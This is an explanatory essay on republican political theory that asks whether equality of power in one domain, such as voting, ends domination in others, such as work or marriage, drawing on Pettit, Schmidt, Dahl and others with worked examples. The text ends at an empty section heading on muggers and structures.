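# Whether Equality in One Area of Power Ends Domination in Others

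## What is non-domination, and what would make it specific to a domain?

Non-domination is a conception of freedom in political philosophy. A person has it when nobody else holds an unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even a power that is never used. The idea goes back to the Roman republic, which is why its present-day defenders call themselves republicans or neo-republicans. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed it most systematically. People hold power over one another in many areas at once, such as work, family life, trade, and war, and two parties may be equals in one area and very unequal in another.

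An employee and the owner of her firm may be equals at the ballot box, where each has one secret vote, while he can still dismiss her for any reason or none, including what she has said about the government. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, discusses nearly the same case, though without the votes. In his version, an indulgent employer lets the employee say what she likes at election time. She speaks and nothing happens to her, but Pettit still denies that she is free in what she says, because she can say it only as long as the employer is willing to let her.

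### Pettit's definition

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), as quoted in Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), holds that one agent has dominating power over another to the extent that the first has "the capacity to interfere", "on an arbitrary basis", "in certain choices that the other is in a position to make".

Start with interference, which Pettit takes to cover a good deal more than force. A choice is a set of options, and another agent interferes in it by removing an option, by replacing it with a different one, by misrepresenting it, or by credibly threatening to do any of these. Dismissal for speaking out is a replacement. The employee had the option of speaking and keeping her job, and in its place she gets the option of speaking and losing it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, writes the penalised option as X-minus, and counts it as a new option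 so long as the person cares about the penalty. Rewards work differently. If the owner offers her a bonus for keeping quiet and she can turn it down, he has added an option and left the old ones alone, so he has not interfered. (If she cannot turn it down, Pettit treats it like a penalty.)

The definition requires only the capacity to do these things, but the capacity has to be real and ready for use. Somebody who might buy the firm next year does not dominate its staff today. Pettit adds that the holder must know of the power, since a person cannot choose to interfere if he has no idea that he could. Oddly, this means that an owner who wrongly believes the law forbids him to dismiss the employee does not dominate her in that respect until somebody corrects him. The employee, however, can be dominated without knowing of the owner's power. If she finds out years later that her job depended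 on his mood, she will be right to say that she was unfree at the time.

The old illustration of an unused capacity is the slave with a kindly master. The master never gives an order that the slave minds, and the slave does as he pleases. The Romans nevertheless called the relation *dominatio* and thought the slave unfree in everything he did. Pettit sees the same structure in a husband who has powers under law or custom that his wife lacks, and in an employer who can fire at will. People in that position sometimes describe it in similar terms. *Are Workers Dominated?* (O'Shea 2019) quotes a London care worker who called the support staff "dependent on the good will of their employer".

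Pettit builds on this to make a general argument against defining freedom as the absence of interference, as the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin did. Berlin rejected Thomas Hobbes's view that an obstacle takes away a person's freedom only if it blocks what the person actually wants to do. If Hobbes were right, Berlin argued, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore held that every option has to be an open door, including the doors nobody intends to push. Pettit agrees, but adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes. A person who walks through still depends on the doorkeeper's permission, which for Pettit makes her choice unfree.

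Not everyone accepts that an unused power is itself harmful. Gädeke reports Jeremy Waldron's objection that talk of capacity is only a way of estimating the probability of interference, and she cites Ian Shapiro for the related view that the capacity creates a potential for domination but is not yet domination. On Waldron's view, a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere has almost nothing to complain of. Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *that* somebody will one day gain power over a person, she has reason to worry in proportion to the odds. If it is possible *for* somebody to interfere with her now, should he so decide, she has that worry and a further complaint, that she is under his power, which remains however low the odds are.

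This shows that the two complaints are different, but not how serious the further complaint is when interference is very unlikely. The kindly master is a poor case for judging that, because so much else is wrong with slavery. (Jake Zuehl has made this point about slavery and caste, and Pettit quotes it with approval.) The employee is a better test, because most of what makes slavery horrible is absent. The reader can ask whether something is still wrong when a decent owner has the power but doesn't use it. Republicans say yes. A reader who says no will find most of the questions that follow less pressing, since to them only the likelihood of interference matters.

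Pettit uses "arbitrary" descriptively, to mean roughly "unchecked". It is the most misunderstood word in the definition, because it sounds like a criticism of power used capriciously or unjustly. An owner who dismisses people only for excellent reasons still has arbitrary power if nothing would stop him from dismissing them for bad ones. A judge who can send people to prison may not have it, if appeals and other controls constrain her decisions. Checks can come from employment law or from employees' ability to strike. Pettit allows that social norms may also be a check, where the powerful would be ostracized or lose esteem for an abuse. The owner's good character is not a check, because he is free to change.

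It follows that interference can also occur without domination. Suppose a woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet and makes him promise to return it only with a day's notice. That evening she asks for the key and he refuses. He has interfered with her choice, but on terms that she set and can revoke, so he does not dominate her.

The remaining clause, "certain choices", limits the power to some range of the other person's possible actions. One person can dominate another in some choices without having power over all of them, and domination comes in degrees. This clause is the basis for the idea of a domain. It also means that republicans need a way to tell which choices matter, since nearly everyone can interfere with nearly everyone else in something trivial.

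Their answer is a list of basic liberties, the choices that are important for living well in a given society. Pettit includes freedom of thought, religion, speech, association and movement, the freedom to own and trade, and the freedom to change one's job. Everyone must be able to exercise these choices at the same time, and the choices must not lose their appeal when everyone does. That rules out a liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes, or to address an assembly whenever one likes. Pettit judges whether people have enough protection in these choices by the "eyeball test", which they pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the other's power to interfere. A person who passes may still be much poorer than her neighbour and have far less influence in the press. He may travel by private plane and she by bus. Pettit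 moves from dominated choices to dominated persons with this test, and the employee seems to fail it in front of her employer, since speech is on the list and she has a good reason to be careful around him.

### A relation with three places

A complaint of domination must specify who holds the power, who is subject to it, and which choices it covers. Without these details, "she is dominated" is incomplete, just as "she is taller" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces the insistence on a dominating agent to Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett, for whom "to be dominated is to have a master". On this view, storms and diseases can ruin lives but cannot dominate anyone, because they are not agents.

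The dominating agent can be a group. Keith Dowding has pointed out that for any person, some set of other people could always stop her from doing what she wants if they all combined. If that were enough for domination, everybody would dominate everybody and there would be little point in complaining about it. Republicans reply that a group dominates only if it can already act together or is on the verge of doing so. The students in a lecture hall could in principle drive the professor out, but no student has reason to expect that the others would follow, so the professor can ignore the possibility. The situation is different when a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The diners have made no plan, but each knows that the rest, and the staff, would back an attempt to throw him out. Lovett calls such a group a latent team.

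Gädeke uses the example of a gunman in a park to show a similar difficulty about who counts as the victim. If the capacity to shoot is enough for domination, he dominates everyone within range, including a sunbather who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination again looks like plain interference. Pettit limits the victims to the people whose vulnerability the gunman has registered. Gädeke does not think this is enough, and concludes that domination requires norms or institutions that mark some people as powerful and others as exposed, so a mere opportunist does not dominate at all. Pettit still holds that he does. The disagreement makes no difference for the employee, because employment law gives the owner his power.

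A harder dispute is about whether structures themselves can dominate. Suppose she resigns, and every other firm in town hires on the same terms. She has no master for now, but she must soon choose one. The nineteenth-century labour republicans thought a worker in this position was already unfree, and Alex Gourevitch, who has studied their writings, calls this "structural domination". Pettit and Lovett reply that the structure makes it almost certain that some owner will dominate her, but that the owner is the one who does it. The labour republicans have a point, since her situation is bad even before any owner hires her. But whether parity between two parties in one area ends domination between them in another is hard to ask without naming both parties. "Domination" will therefore mean a relation between agents, with laws and markets among the things that give one agent power over another.

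### What a power rests on, what it covers, and whom

Political scientists reached a similar conclusion about power in general, for reasons unrelated to freedom. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), says scholars tended to treat power loosely until Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan published *Power and Society* in 1950. Lasswell and Kaplan complained that people had confused the subject by failing to see that power may rest on different bases, each covering a different range of things. A ruler's army and a priest's authority, for example, get people to do different things.

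In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl made this more exact. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, begins from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He then says that "the President has power over Congress" is hardly worth asserting until one adds four things. The base is the stock of resources on which the President can draw, such as patronage and the veto. The means are what he does with them, for instance threatening a veto. The scope is the set of responses that he can get, such as the passing of a bill. The amount is how much difference he makes, which Dahl writes as a difference between two probabilities:

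M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays if left alone. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in 100. So M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and Dahl has a great deal of power over Jones's holiday reading. We can't tell from that number whether Dahl could get Jones to cut his hair. To use invented figures for the employee, suppose she would keep quiet about politics with probability 0.4 when the owner leaves her alone and 0.9 when he threatens to dismiss her. His power over her silence is then 0.5.

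Dahl's notion is wider than Pettit's because it has no clause about arbitrariness. A judge bound by appeals and precedent can have a very high M over the people in her court without dominating any of them. But the two notions fit together well in the case of a kindly master who never makes a threat. He can still have a high M, because M depends on what *would* follow if he made one.

Dahl doubted that anyone could add up different kinds of power. He could almost certainly get each of ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought no one could say whether he or the police had more power, because the two cases differ in the responses, the number of people and the change in probability, and he knew of no valid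 way to put the three on one scale. Baldwin makes the same point about states in *Power and International Relations*. Japan may have more influence over economic matters than over military ones, and North Korea the reverse. Money measures purchasing power across all kinds of goods, but political power has no such unit, so estimates of a country's "overall power" tend to be controversial.

"Domain" has had at least two meanings in this literature, and neither is what people mean when they ask whether freedom is domain-specific.

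| What the term picks out | Dahl (1957) | Baldwin | Term from here on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The resource behind the power | base (also "source" or "domain") | power resource | source of power |
| The matters that it covers | scope | scope | domain |
| The people that it covers | number of respondents | domain | the parties, by name |

From here on, a domain means an area of choices or activity, such as work, family life, trade or war. The political scientists call this scope. A source of power is separate from a domain, and one source may give someone power in several domains.

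### Three meanings of "domain-specific"

Parity is rough equality of power between two parties within a stated domain. Saying that non-domination is specific to a domain may mean that parity in one domain leaves domination in another in place. This is the persistence claim. The employee and the owner have parity in voting, but her equal vote does not by itself limit his power to dismiss her, so the persistence claim is true in their case. Voters together might limit that power by passing a law against dismissal for political speech, but until they do, he can dismiss her as easily as before.

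A separate claim, the containment claim, is that domination in one domain does not spread to others. If it held for the employee, the owner could push her around over shifts and holidays, but she would be as free as he is once she left work. But he can fire her for what she says about the government, so his power as her employer reaches into her life as a citizen. The containment claim is therefore false in the same case where the persistence claim is true. The owner's power to fire her covered both domains from the start, so he did not have to build up a second kind of power, as he would if he used his profits to buy the local newspaper.

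Two mistakes could blur this result. The first is to sort domains by the source of the power instead of by the choices it affects. Anything the owner can control by threatening her job, including her political speech, then counts as "work", which makes containment true by definition and uninformative. The second is to be vague about which domain the two are equal in. With a secret ballot they are equals in casting a vote, but they are not equals in politics as a whole, which includes speaking and organising, because he can punish her for speaking and she cannot punish him. A failure of containment may therefore undermine the parity that the persistence claim assumes, so a statement that two parties are "equals in law" or "equals in arms" first needs checking for this problem.

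A more radical view is that a person has no overall standing. On this view, the employee is an equal at the polls and unfree in what she says, and once we have described every domain this way, there is no further question of whether she is free overall. Dahl's trouble with the students and the police lends this view some support, since if powers do not add up, freedoms may not either. But Pettit rejects the idea that people are free in virtue of how much free choice they enjoy, partly because that quantity is hard to measure. He treats being a free person as a status that requires adequate protection across the basic liberties, and a person can fall below that standard without anyone computing a total.

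The persistence claim also does not imply that there is no overall standing. A republican can agree that the employee's vote leaves the owner's power where it was, and conclude that she is not yet a free person. The two views differ over what she would gain from a reform that made her the owner's equal in another domain, such as court, but left his power to dismiss her intact. If there is no overall standing, she is freer in that domain, and there is no further question about whether she is free overall. If there is, she may have gained real protection but still have to watch what she says in front of him.

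## Does parity end domination even within one domain?

Equal power in a domain does not always remove domination there. Two people with loaded guns are equals, but either can still kill the other. The employee and the owner have one vote each, and neither dominates the other in casting it. This is because the ballot is secret, which leaves each of them with no way to interfere in how the other votes.

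### Lovett's imbalance condition

Until recently, republicans tended to assume that domination requires unequal power. Lovett's definition in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) includes this assumption. First, the weaker party must depend on the relationship, meaning she would lose a good deal by leaving it. An employee who could get an equally good job tomorrow hardly depends on her current one. Second, the other party must have more power over her than she has over him. Third, his power must be arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett considers power arbitrary when no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it.

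If two parties have equal power, the second condition fails, so neither dominates the other, however lawless their relationship is. This follows from the definition alone and doesn't settle whether equals who could shoot each other at any moment have anything to complain about.

Before making his own case in *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae sets out a more substantive reason to expect parity to end domination. If B can do to A whatever A can do to B, B can threaten to retaliate, which seems to keep A's power in check. In that case A's power over B is not arbitrary, and Lovett's second condition adds nothing to his third. Whether this argument works depends on how much the ability to retaliate protects B.

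### Schmidt's gunslingers

In *Domination without Inequality?* (2018), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt challenged the assumption that people with equal power cannot dominate one another. In his Wild West case, everybody is such a good shot that whoever fires first will almost certainly kill. Nobody avenges the dead, and no law allows anyone to prosecute the killer. Nobody has more power than anybody else, yet each person stays alive only as long as all the others choose not to shoot. Schmidt concludes that they dominate one another, and calls this mutual domination.

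Schmidt's distinction between preventive, abortive and responsive control over another person's interference helps show what is missing in Wild West. If a gunman might shoot me, control is preventive when somebody locks the gun away beforehand, abortive when somebody knocks it aside as he draws, and responsive when he holds back because he knows somebody would punish him afterwards. Responsive control does not stop an attack that has begun, so it protects the victim only if the attacker thinks ahead and cares about the consequences.

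Nobody in Wild West has abortive or responsive control, because a shot kills its victim before she can stop it or retaliate. Each person has a crude kind of preventive control, since she can shoot first, but everyone knows that the others can too, which gives each of them another reason to be afraid. Someone who can make herself safe from her neighbour only by killing him depends on his will for as long as they are both alive.

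So the argument from retaliation fails in Wild West, but only because Schmidt's set-up rules retaliation out. A defender of parity will want to consider a case where the victim can retaliate.

### When both sides can hit back

In the simplest form of symmetrical destruction, two people each hold a button that kills them both. Neither can stop the other from pressing it or retaliate afterwards, but whoever presses it dies as surely as if the victim had retaliated. Each therefore has an excellent reason not to press it. If one of them despairs and stops caring whether he lives, he no longer has that reason, and nothing else protects the other person.

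Mutual assured destruction (MAD) puts two nuclear states in a similar position. The United States and the Soviet Union roughly reached it during the Cold War. Each state can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so each has responsive control. Neither has much preventive control, because it cannot find and destroy all of the other's weapons in advance, or much abortive control, because it cannot shoot down most of the missiles in flight. The parity depends on these weaknesses, because a state that gained reliable preventive or abortive control could attack without being destroyed in return.

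Schmidt holds that domination survives parity even within one domain. Each side is safe because the other would rather survive than destroy its rival, and believes that retaliation would come. A nuclear rival holds back out of prudence, much as a kindly master leaves a slave alone out of affection. Prudence is probably more dependable than affection, and the threatened state, unlike the slave, has done something to bring about its rival's restraint. A republican can therefore prefer mutual deterrence to a nuclear monopoly and still deny that deterrence makes either side free.

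The ordinary citizens of these states are in a worse position than their governments. Pettit assumes that if the domination of a collective agent matters, it matters because of what it does to the agent's members. A citizen of a nuclear state has no missiles and cannot order retaliation. She therefore lacks the parity that her government has with the foreign government, and she is among those a first strike would kill.

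Damaging information can produce the same structure without any weapons. Suppose the employee finds proof that the owner has evaded tax for years. He can still dismiss her for her politics, but now she can get him sent to prison, and each fears the other's threat equally. Both have responsive control. She can speak her mind at election time as long as his fear of prison outweighs his anger at her opinions. Once she reports him, she has nothing left to threaten him with. Until then, he has to be careful around her, even about matters that have nothing to do with her job.

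One might object that the law, too, works mostly by responsive control. A law against murder leaves murder physically possible and punishes it afterwards. If the prospect of punishment by a court can free people from one another's power, perhaps the prospect of retaliation can too. Pettit's own account makes this objection harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as accepting "external checks that remove or replace the interference option", and he treats a penalty as a way of replacing an option. A credible threat to retaliate would seem to be such a check.

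The best answer is that a court's power to punish differs from a victim's power to retaliate. A court can act when the victim is dead or too frightened to act, and rules limit whom it can punish and for what. A victim's power to retaliate usually has no such limits. A missile kept to retaliate against a first strike could also be used to launch one, and the employee can use the tax evidence to demand a promotion as easily as to protect her job. A missile that could be fired only in reply would be much more like a law. Ordinary missiles let each side attack the other as well as protect itself, so giving them to both sides cannot free them both. Schmidt makes the general point in a later paper on collective unfreedom, about prisoners with equal power over one another: "Simple power equality does not guarantee good republican control."

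### Ingratiation between equals

Republicans have always complained that people under another's power have to flatter him and watch what they say. Schmidt argues that equals who dominate each other also have reason to behave like this, which would make mutual domination more like the familiar kind. Schmidt adds that one of them may have more reason than the other, because people with the same power can differ in their attitudes to risk.

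Suppose the two people with the buttons share a house and both want the larger bedroom. To use invented figures, he will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to get the room, and she will accept 1 in 100. She flies into a rage, and he judges that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance she will press the button if he refuses her. That is more risk than he will accept, so he gives her the room. If he had raged in the same way, she would have accepted the risk and refused him. After a few such evenings, he will give way before she asks, and he will probably try to please her in other ways, such as by laughing at her jokes.

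On Dahl's measure she has more power than he does, because her pressure changes what he does by more than his changes what she does. They may therefore never have been equals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Andreas Bengtson with an argument that Schmidt's examples involve unequal power. This defence of parity is uncomfortable because it implies that two parties with exactly the same weapons can be unequal in power because of their temperaments, which no redistribution of weapons would fix. Schmidt's main argument also doesn't need the difference in temperament, since two equally nervous people would still each live at the other's discretion.

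### Is this really domination?

An obvious objection is that the word "domination" implies inequality. *Dominus* means master, and it is hard to see how two people could be each other's master. Specialists' usage has been shifting, however. In 2020 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described the basic idea of domination as an "unjust imbalance of power". The 2025 revision drops "imbalance" from that description and says only that domination typically involves one. In 2022 Lovett gave up his own requirement that power be unequal, in response to Schmidt's arguments. Pettit's recent definition does not require inequality, although his examples often mention "asymmetries" of power.

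MacRae thinks that this shift is a mistake. He grants that the gunslingers depend on one another's arbitrary will, but he denies that this is domination. He argues that if equals can dominate each other, then domination need not involve inferior status, servitude or mastery, an inability to look others in the eye, or pressure to ingratiate oneself. The concept also no longer identifies what is distinctively wrong in the cases that made it attractive, such as the kindly master and the benevolent despot, and it is harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable, at least on the face of it. MacRae claims that Schmidt's position changes the concept more than people have noticed, not that it is incoherent.

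He is right about mastery and servitude, which make no sense between equals. Ingratiation is less clear, given the two housemates. The eyeball test also seems to count against him, since everybody in Wild West has an excellent reason for fear. (Pettit does also describe passing the test as relating to others as an equal, which helps MacRae.)

The third and most interesting difficulty concerns complaints. Imagine two climbers roped together on a cliff, each with a knife that could cut the rope. Each could kill the other, yet it would be very strange for either to complain of being dominated. This may be partly because there is nobody to complain to. Pettit allows that a complaint about domination can be addressed to a bystander who could put things right, rather than to an offender, and he has the state in mind. The gunslingers could complain to anyone who was able to provide a sheriff and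 had not done so, but nobody is able to give the climbers similar protection.

Another objection is that mutual dependence, whether or not it counts as domination, is less bad than one-sided dependence. Schmidt can accept that this is often true. Nobody in Wild West has to live as an inferior, which is a real advantage over slavery. But this does not make the gunslingers free. Pettit says that free persons need security in their basic liberties that is both equal and adequate, and the gunslingers' security is equal but far from adequate. Mutual dependence can also be worse than one-sided dependence, since most people would rather work for an owner who can fire them than live among strangers who can shoot them with impunity.

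Schmidt had also argued that mutual domination is a problem that republicanism identifies and relational egalitarianism misses. Relational egalitarians hold that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals. In *Republicanism and/or Relational Egalitarianism?*, Bengtson (2022) replies that relational egalitarians, on a plausible understanding of their view, object to mutual domination too. If so, one can condemn Wild West without being a republican.

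MacRae's usage has some appeal, but this report uses "domination" in its earlier sense, which does not require unequal power. Readers who prefer his usage can call the cases between equals "mutual dependence", but the gunslingers are in the same danger under either term.

### Equalising power or abolishing it

In *Republicanism*, Pettit describes two ways to end domination. Under reciprocal power, the weaker party gets the means to defend herself, which makes the two sides more equal. Under constitutional provision, an authority takes away the stronger party's power to interfere at will. The tax evidence gives the employee reciprocal power. A law against dismissal for political speech would be constitutional provision, and it would protect her without putting the owner at her mercy. Pettit now writes that the law may protect people directly or enable them to protect themselves, for instance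 by suing, filing for divorce or organising a strike. The two methods can be combined, as in a lawful strike, where workers use reciprocal power within rules.

If equals can dominate each other, reciprocal power on its own may only turn one-sided domination into mutual domination. Schmidt concludes that it is sometimes better to abolish a power than to equalise it, and his example is gun control. The case for arming everybody rests partly on equality, since a gun lets a small person face a large one on equal terms. But arming everybody also moves them closer to Wild West, because a gun bought for protection could also kill the neighbours. A gun gives its owner some abortive control over an attacker she sees coming, but very little over one who shoots without warning.

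Gun control has drawbacks by republican standards. It leaves the physically strong with an advantage over the weak, although this advantage is less deadly and easier for bystanders or the police to counter. It works badly if only the law-abiding hand in their guns. Most seriously, it leaves the state as the only well-armed party. Pettit recognises the old republican worry that whoever guards citizens against one another may come to dominate them all. So abolishing private power reduces domination overall only if citizens can control the state that enforces the ban. Two nuclear powers have no such state above them, which makes constitutional provision much harder to apply to them than to gun owners.

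Parity is not necessary for non-domination either, since a judge constrained by appeals need not dominate the people in her court. The secret ballot gives the employee and the owner both parity and non-domination, while the tax evidence gives them only parity. Schmidt also remarks that two parties may hold opposite advantages in different spheres, which is another way for each to dominate the other. Knowing that two parties are equals at work, in trade or in arms is therefore not enough to tell whether either dominates the other there. That also depends on what each could do to the other, and whether anything besides their own choice would prevent them from doing it.

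## Is domination a matter of single choices or of a person's whole standing?

Suppose Ruth runs the firm where her husband, Daniel, works, and she can dismiss him for any reason or none. Daniel is the legal head of their household, and Ruth cannot travel abroad, open a bank account or move house without his signature. Each dominates the other somewhere, which illustrates Schmidt's remark that two parties may hold opposite advantages in different spheres. To keep the case simple, suppose also that neither can use power in one sphere to get their way in the other.

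It is less clear whether either of them is free overall. Ruth might be a free person with a problem at home, or an unfree person with a good job. Or it might be a mistake to look for an overall answer beyond the separate facts about her home and her job.

### Domination choice by choice

Pettit's 1997 definition fits the last of these answers. It covers anyone who has unchecked power over another "in certain choices", so we can apply it separately to Ruth's travel and Daniel's job without combining the results. On this local reading, a full account of someone's freedom is a list of the choices in which they are dominated and those in which they are not.

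Some entries on the list are worse than others. In his early work, Pettit measured domination by its intensity and its extent. Roughly, intensity is how easily and severely the dominator can interfere in a given choice, and extent is how many choices he can interfere in. If Daniel can stop a trip by leaving a form unsigned, his power over Ruth's travel is more intense than if he first had to persuade a judge. If he could also choose her doctor, his power over her would have a greater extent. Pettit has since listed five ways power over even a single choice can vary: how comfortable its holder is with intruding, whether the power lasts or depends on a lucky opportunity, whether he uses it, whether he can remove an option or only penalise or misrepresent it, and how much difficulty or danger he would face in interfering.

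The local reading is useful to reformers because "Ruth needs Daniel's signature to travel" shows more clearly what needs to change than "Ruth is unfree" does. *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) argues, against Pettit, that republicans do better to speak of free choices than of free persons for most purposes other than rhetoric.

A list of anyone's dominated choices would be very long. In *What is social hierarchy?*, van Wietmarschen (2021) borrows an example from Pettit in which two people want to read the only copy of a newspaper and one grabs it first. He points out that in any realistic relationship each person will dominate some of the other's choices. Even in a country with equal marriage laws, either spouse can hide the other's car keys. So republicans need to explain which dominated choices matter, and when having them makes someone a dominated person.

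### What makes a person free

Pettit starts with a person's status. The Romans equated a free person, or *liber*, with a citizen, so freedom was primarily a status rather than a set of choices. In Pettit's version, someone has this status if she is undominated across an adequate breadth of choice, has safeguards of adequate depth for those choices, and is equal to others in both respects. Breadth is about which liberties the safeguards cover, and depth is about how strong the safeguards are.

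Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, finds much the same structure in Pettit's 2007 article *Free Persons and Free Choices*. There Pettit distinguishes agency-freedom from being a free person. Agency-freedom comes in degrees and is a person's protection against interference, including interference that others could have chosen but did not. Being a free person, which need not come in degrees, means having agency-freedom of sufficient range and extent. Ruth can therefore have more agency-freedom than she had last year and still not be a free person.

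Pettit rejects measuring a person's freedom by how much free choice she has, mainly on grounds of equality. Some people will always have more choice than others, so if freedom were proportional to free choice, the traditional idea that free persons are equally free would be lost. In his 2026 paper he quotes Cicero on the liberty of Roman citizens: "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all".

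Cicero's demand doesn't settle the case of Ruth and Daniel, however, because they are about equally badly off and so could claim to meet it. Like the gunslingers, they are equal but not adequately secure, and Pettit requires adequate security in every basic liberty, including Ruth's freedom of movement.

Separating persons from choices also helps with a question about reform. Suppose parliament repeals the family law. Daniel loses the choice to forbid his wife to travel, and someone who counted choices might weigh his loss against her gain. Beaumont thinks John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal, handled such cases better than Pettit does. In an 1870 speech, Mill joked about people who would say he did not love liberty because he would not let kings hang anyone they pleased. As Beaumont reads him, Mill held that would-be dominators lose a freedom of choice when the law restrains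 them, but that this loss does not make them unfree persons. Beaumont argues that Pettit cannot say this, because Pettit holds that whatever makes a person unfree in a choice also compromises her freedom as a person.

Whoever is right about that, Pettit has a reason not to count Daniel's loss against the reform. The freedom to forbid a spouse's travel cannot be a basic liberty, because not everyone could have it along with freedom of movement.

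Another worry is that Pettit's account is circular. Pettit uses the eyeball test to decide both which liberties are basic and how much protection is enough. Van Wietmarschen observes that "deference" and "walking tall" are terms of social equality, and concludes that Pettit explains the domination of persons by social hierarchy instead of the other way round. He is right about the language, and Pettit now says openly that free persons relate to one another as equals. But the test counts only those reasons for fear or deference that come from another's power to interfere. A man does not fail it just because he feels small beside his famous neighbour, and we can describe what Ruth has to fear from Daniel without mentioning rank. Van Wietmarschen does show that we cannot tell from a list of dominated choices who is a dominated person unless we also have a view about how much exposure to another's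 power is compatible with being that person's equal.

### Whether anyone has an overall standing

van Wietmarschen also makes a more radical claim, that "there is no such thing as a person's overall or aggregate social standing". This follows fairly directly from what he takes a hierarchy to be. For him it consists of social norms about how the members of a group should treat and regard one another. One position is higher than another if people who follow the norms thereby value its occupants more. Norms of this kind apply within particular groups and circumstances, and so do the positions they create. The same boy can be a star in an online gaming community and an outcast at school. There are norms for how gamers should treat him and norms for how his classmates should, but no norms for how anyone should treat the sum of the two.

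He allows that one context can affect another. A congregation may treat a church volunteer differently because the volunteer is a man or a woman, or works as a prison guard during the week. This changes the volunteer's position in the church, but it does not combine the church and the prison into one hierarchy.

Although van Wietmarschen is writing about hierarchy, not freedom, his point also applies to Ruth and Daniel. The firm's norms put her above him, the household's norms put him above her, and no third set of norms makes the two rankings cancel out. A friend who told them they were equal overall would not be describing any relationship they actually have.

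But a free person's standing need not be a net total of their positions in different areas. Van Wietmarschen accepts that people may hold positions in a whole political society, and gives social class as a possible example. Citizenship can be another. Its laws and norms apply to everyone and determine what people may do at home and at work as well as in public. If Ruth's country gives wives fewer protections than husbands, she has a lower position as a citizen, and we can see this without adding up her positions in her marriage and her job. So his argument counts against totals, which Pettit doesn't want either, but not against a status that requires security in several areas at once.

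### Three ways to combine domains

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose each person's security against the other ranges from 0 (entirely at the other's mercy) to 1 (fully protected), and 0.6 is adequate in either domain. Ruth has 0.9 at work and 0.2 at home, while Daniel has 0.2 at work and 0.9 at home.

One could then add up each person's scores and check whether the total reaches 1.2, twice 0.6. One could instead judge people by their worst domain, or set a threshold and call someone free only if she has at least 0.6 in every domain. The table applies all three rules to the couple as they are now and to Ruth after two possible reforms.

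| Case | Work | Home | Total (1.2 needed) | Worst domain | At least 0.6 in each? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel now | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1, fails | 0.2 | No |
| Ruth now | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1, fails | 0.2 | No |
| Ruth, safer at work | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2, passes | 0.2 | No |
| Ruth, safer at home | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5, passes | 0.6 | Yes |

If Ruth becomes slightly safer at work, where she was already very safe, she can count as free under the adding-up rule even though she still needs Daniel's signature to leave the country. Neither of the other rules lets an advantage in one domain cancel domination in another in this way.

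The problem gets worse with more domains. If there are ten basic liberties, each scored from 0 to 1, and the pass mark is a demanding 9 out of 10, a person with perfect security in nine and none in the tenth, such as freedom from assault, still passes. Raising the mark to 9.5 would exclude her, but it would also exclude someone who scores 0.94 in every domain and has very little cause for complaint.

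A defender of adding up scores might reply that advantages do compensate for one another. If the two domains are not sealed off, Daniel may sign whatever Ruth puts in front of him because he wants to keep his job. But then Ruth is safer at home than her score of 0.2 suggests, so that score should be raised, and adding her power at work as well would count it twice. The score should not rise by very much, because her protection would be a threat of retaliation, and equals who rely on such threats can still be at each other's mercy.

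The worst-domain rule and the threshold rule are close relatives. If the same threshold *t* applies everywhere, then for security scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *t* exactly when every *s*ᵢ ≥ *t*.

The worst-domain rule and the threshold rule can give different results for people who are above the threshold in every domain. A person who scores 0.7 in one domain and 0.9 in another is less free than someone who scores 0.8 in both under the worst-domain rule, but both count as free under the threshold rule. The threshold rule is closer to Pettit, who says that people with different choices and different resources may count equally as free persons.

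A threshold standard also requires the least measurement. Adding up domains requires a common unit, so that a tenth of a point at work is worth the same as a tenth at home. Finding the worst domain requires a way to tell which of two domains is worse. Applying thresholds requires only knowing whether each domain passes its own mark, and the mark can be higher for bodily safety than for banking. Avoiding a common scale is a considerable advantage. Dahl doubted that anyone could put different kinds of power on one scale, and Pettit's five dimensions of variation suggest that even freedom in a single choice can't be measured on one.

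According to the publisher's description of Pettit's *On the People's Terms*, free persons are protected in the same fundamental choices on the same public basis. In a later footnote, Pettit grants that people could in principle have different packages of choices and all still pass the eyeball test, though he finds it hard to see how this would work in practice. Even in principle, different packages wouldn't make up for the domination between Ruth and Daniel, because each has good reason to fear the other in some area, and a package that leaves someone with such a reason fails the test.

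If the threshold rule is right, the idea of an overall standing supports the persistence claim, because gains in one domain cannot lift another above its threshold. The local reading also supports it, since changing one item on a list leaves the others as they were. Only someone who adds up gains and losses across domains can say that Ruth's domination at home no longer counts against her freedom because things are going so well at work.

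However, the threshold rule does not show that domination spreads. Ruth is not a free person, but that is a judgment about all her domains together, and it does not give Daniel any power in her office.

### Muggers, structures and the worry that nobody is free

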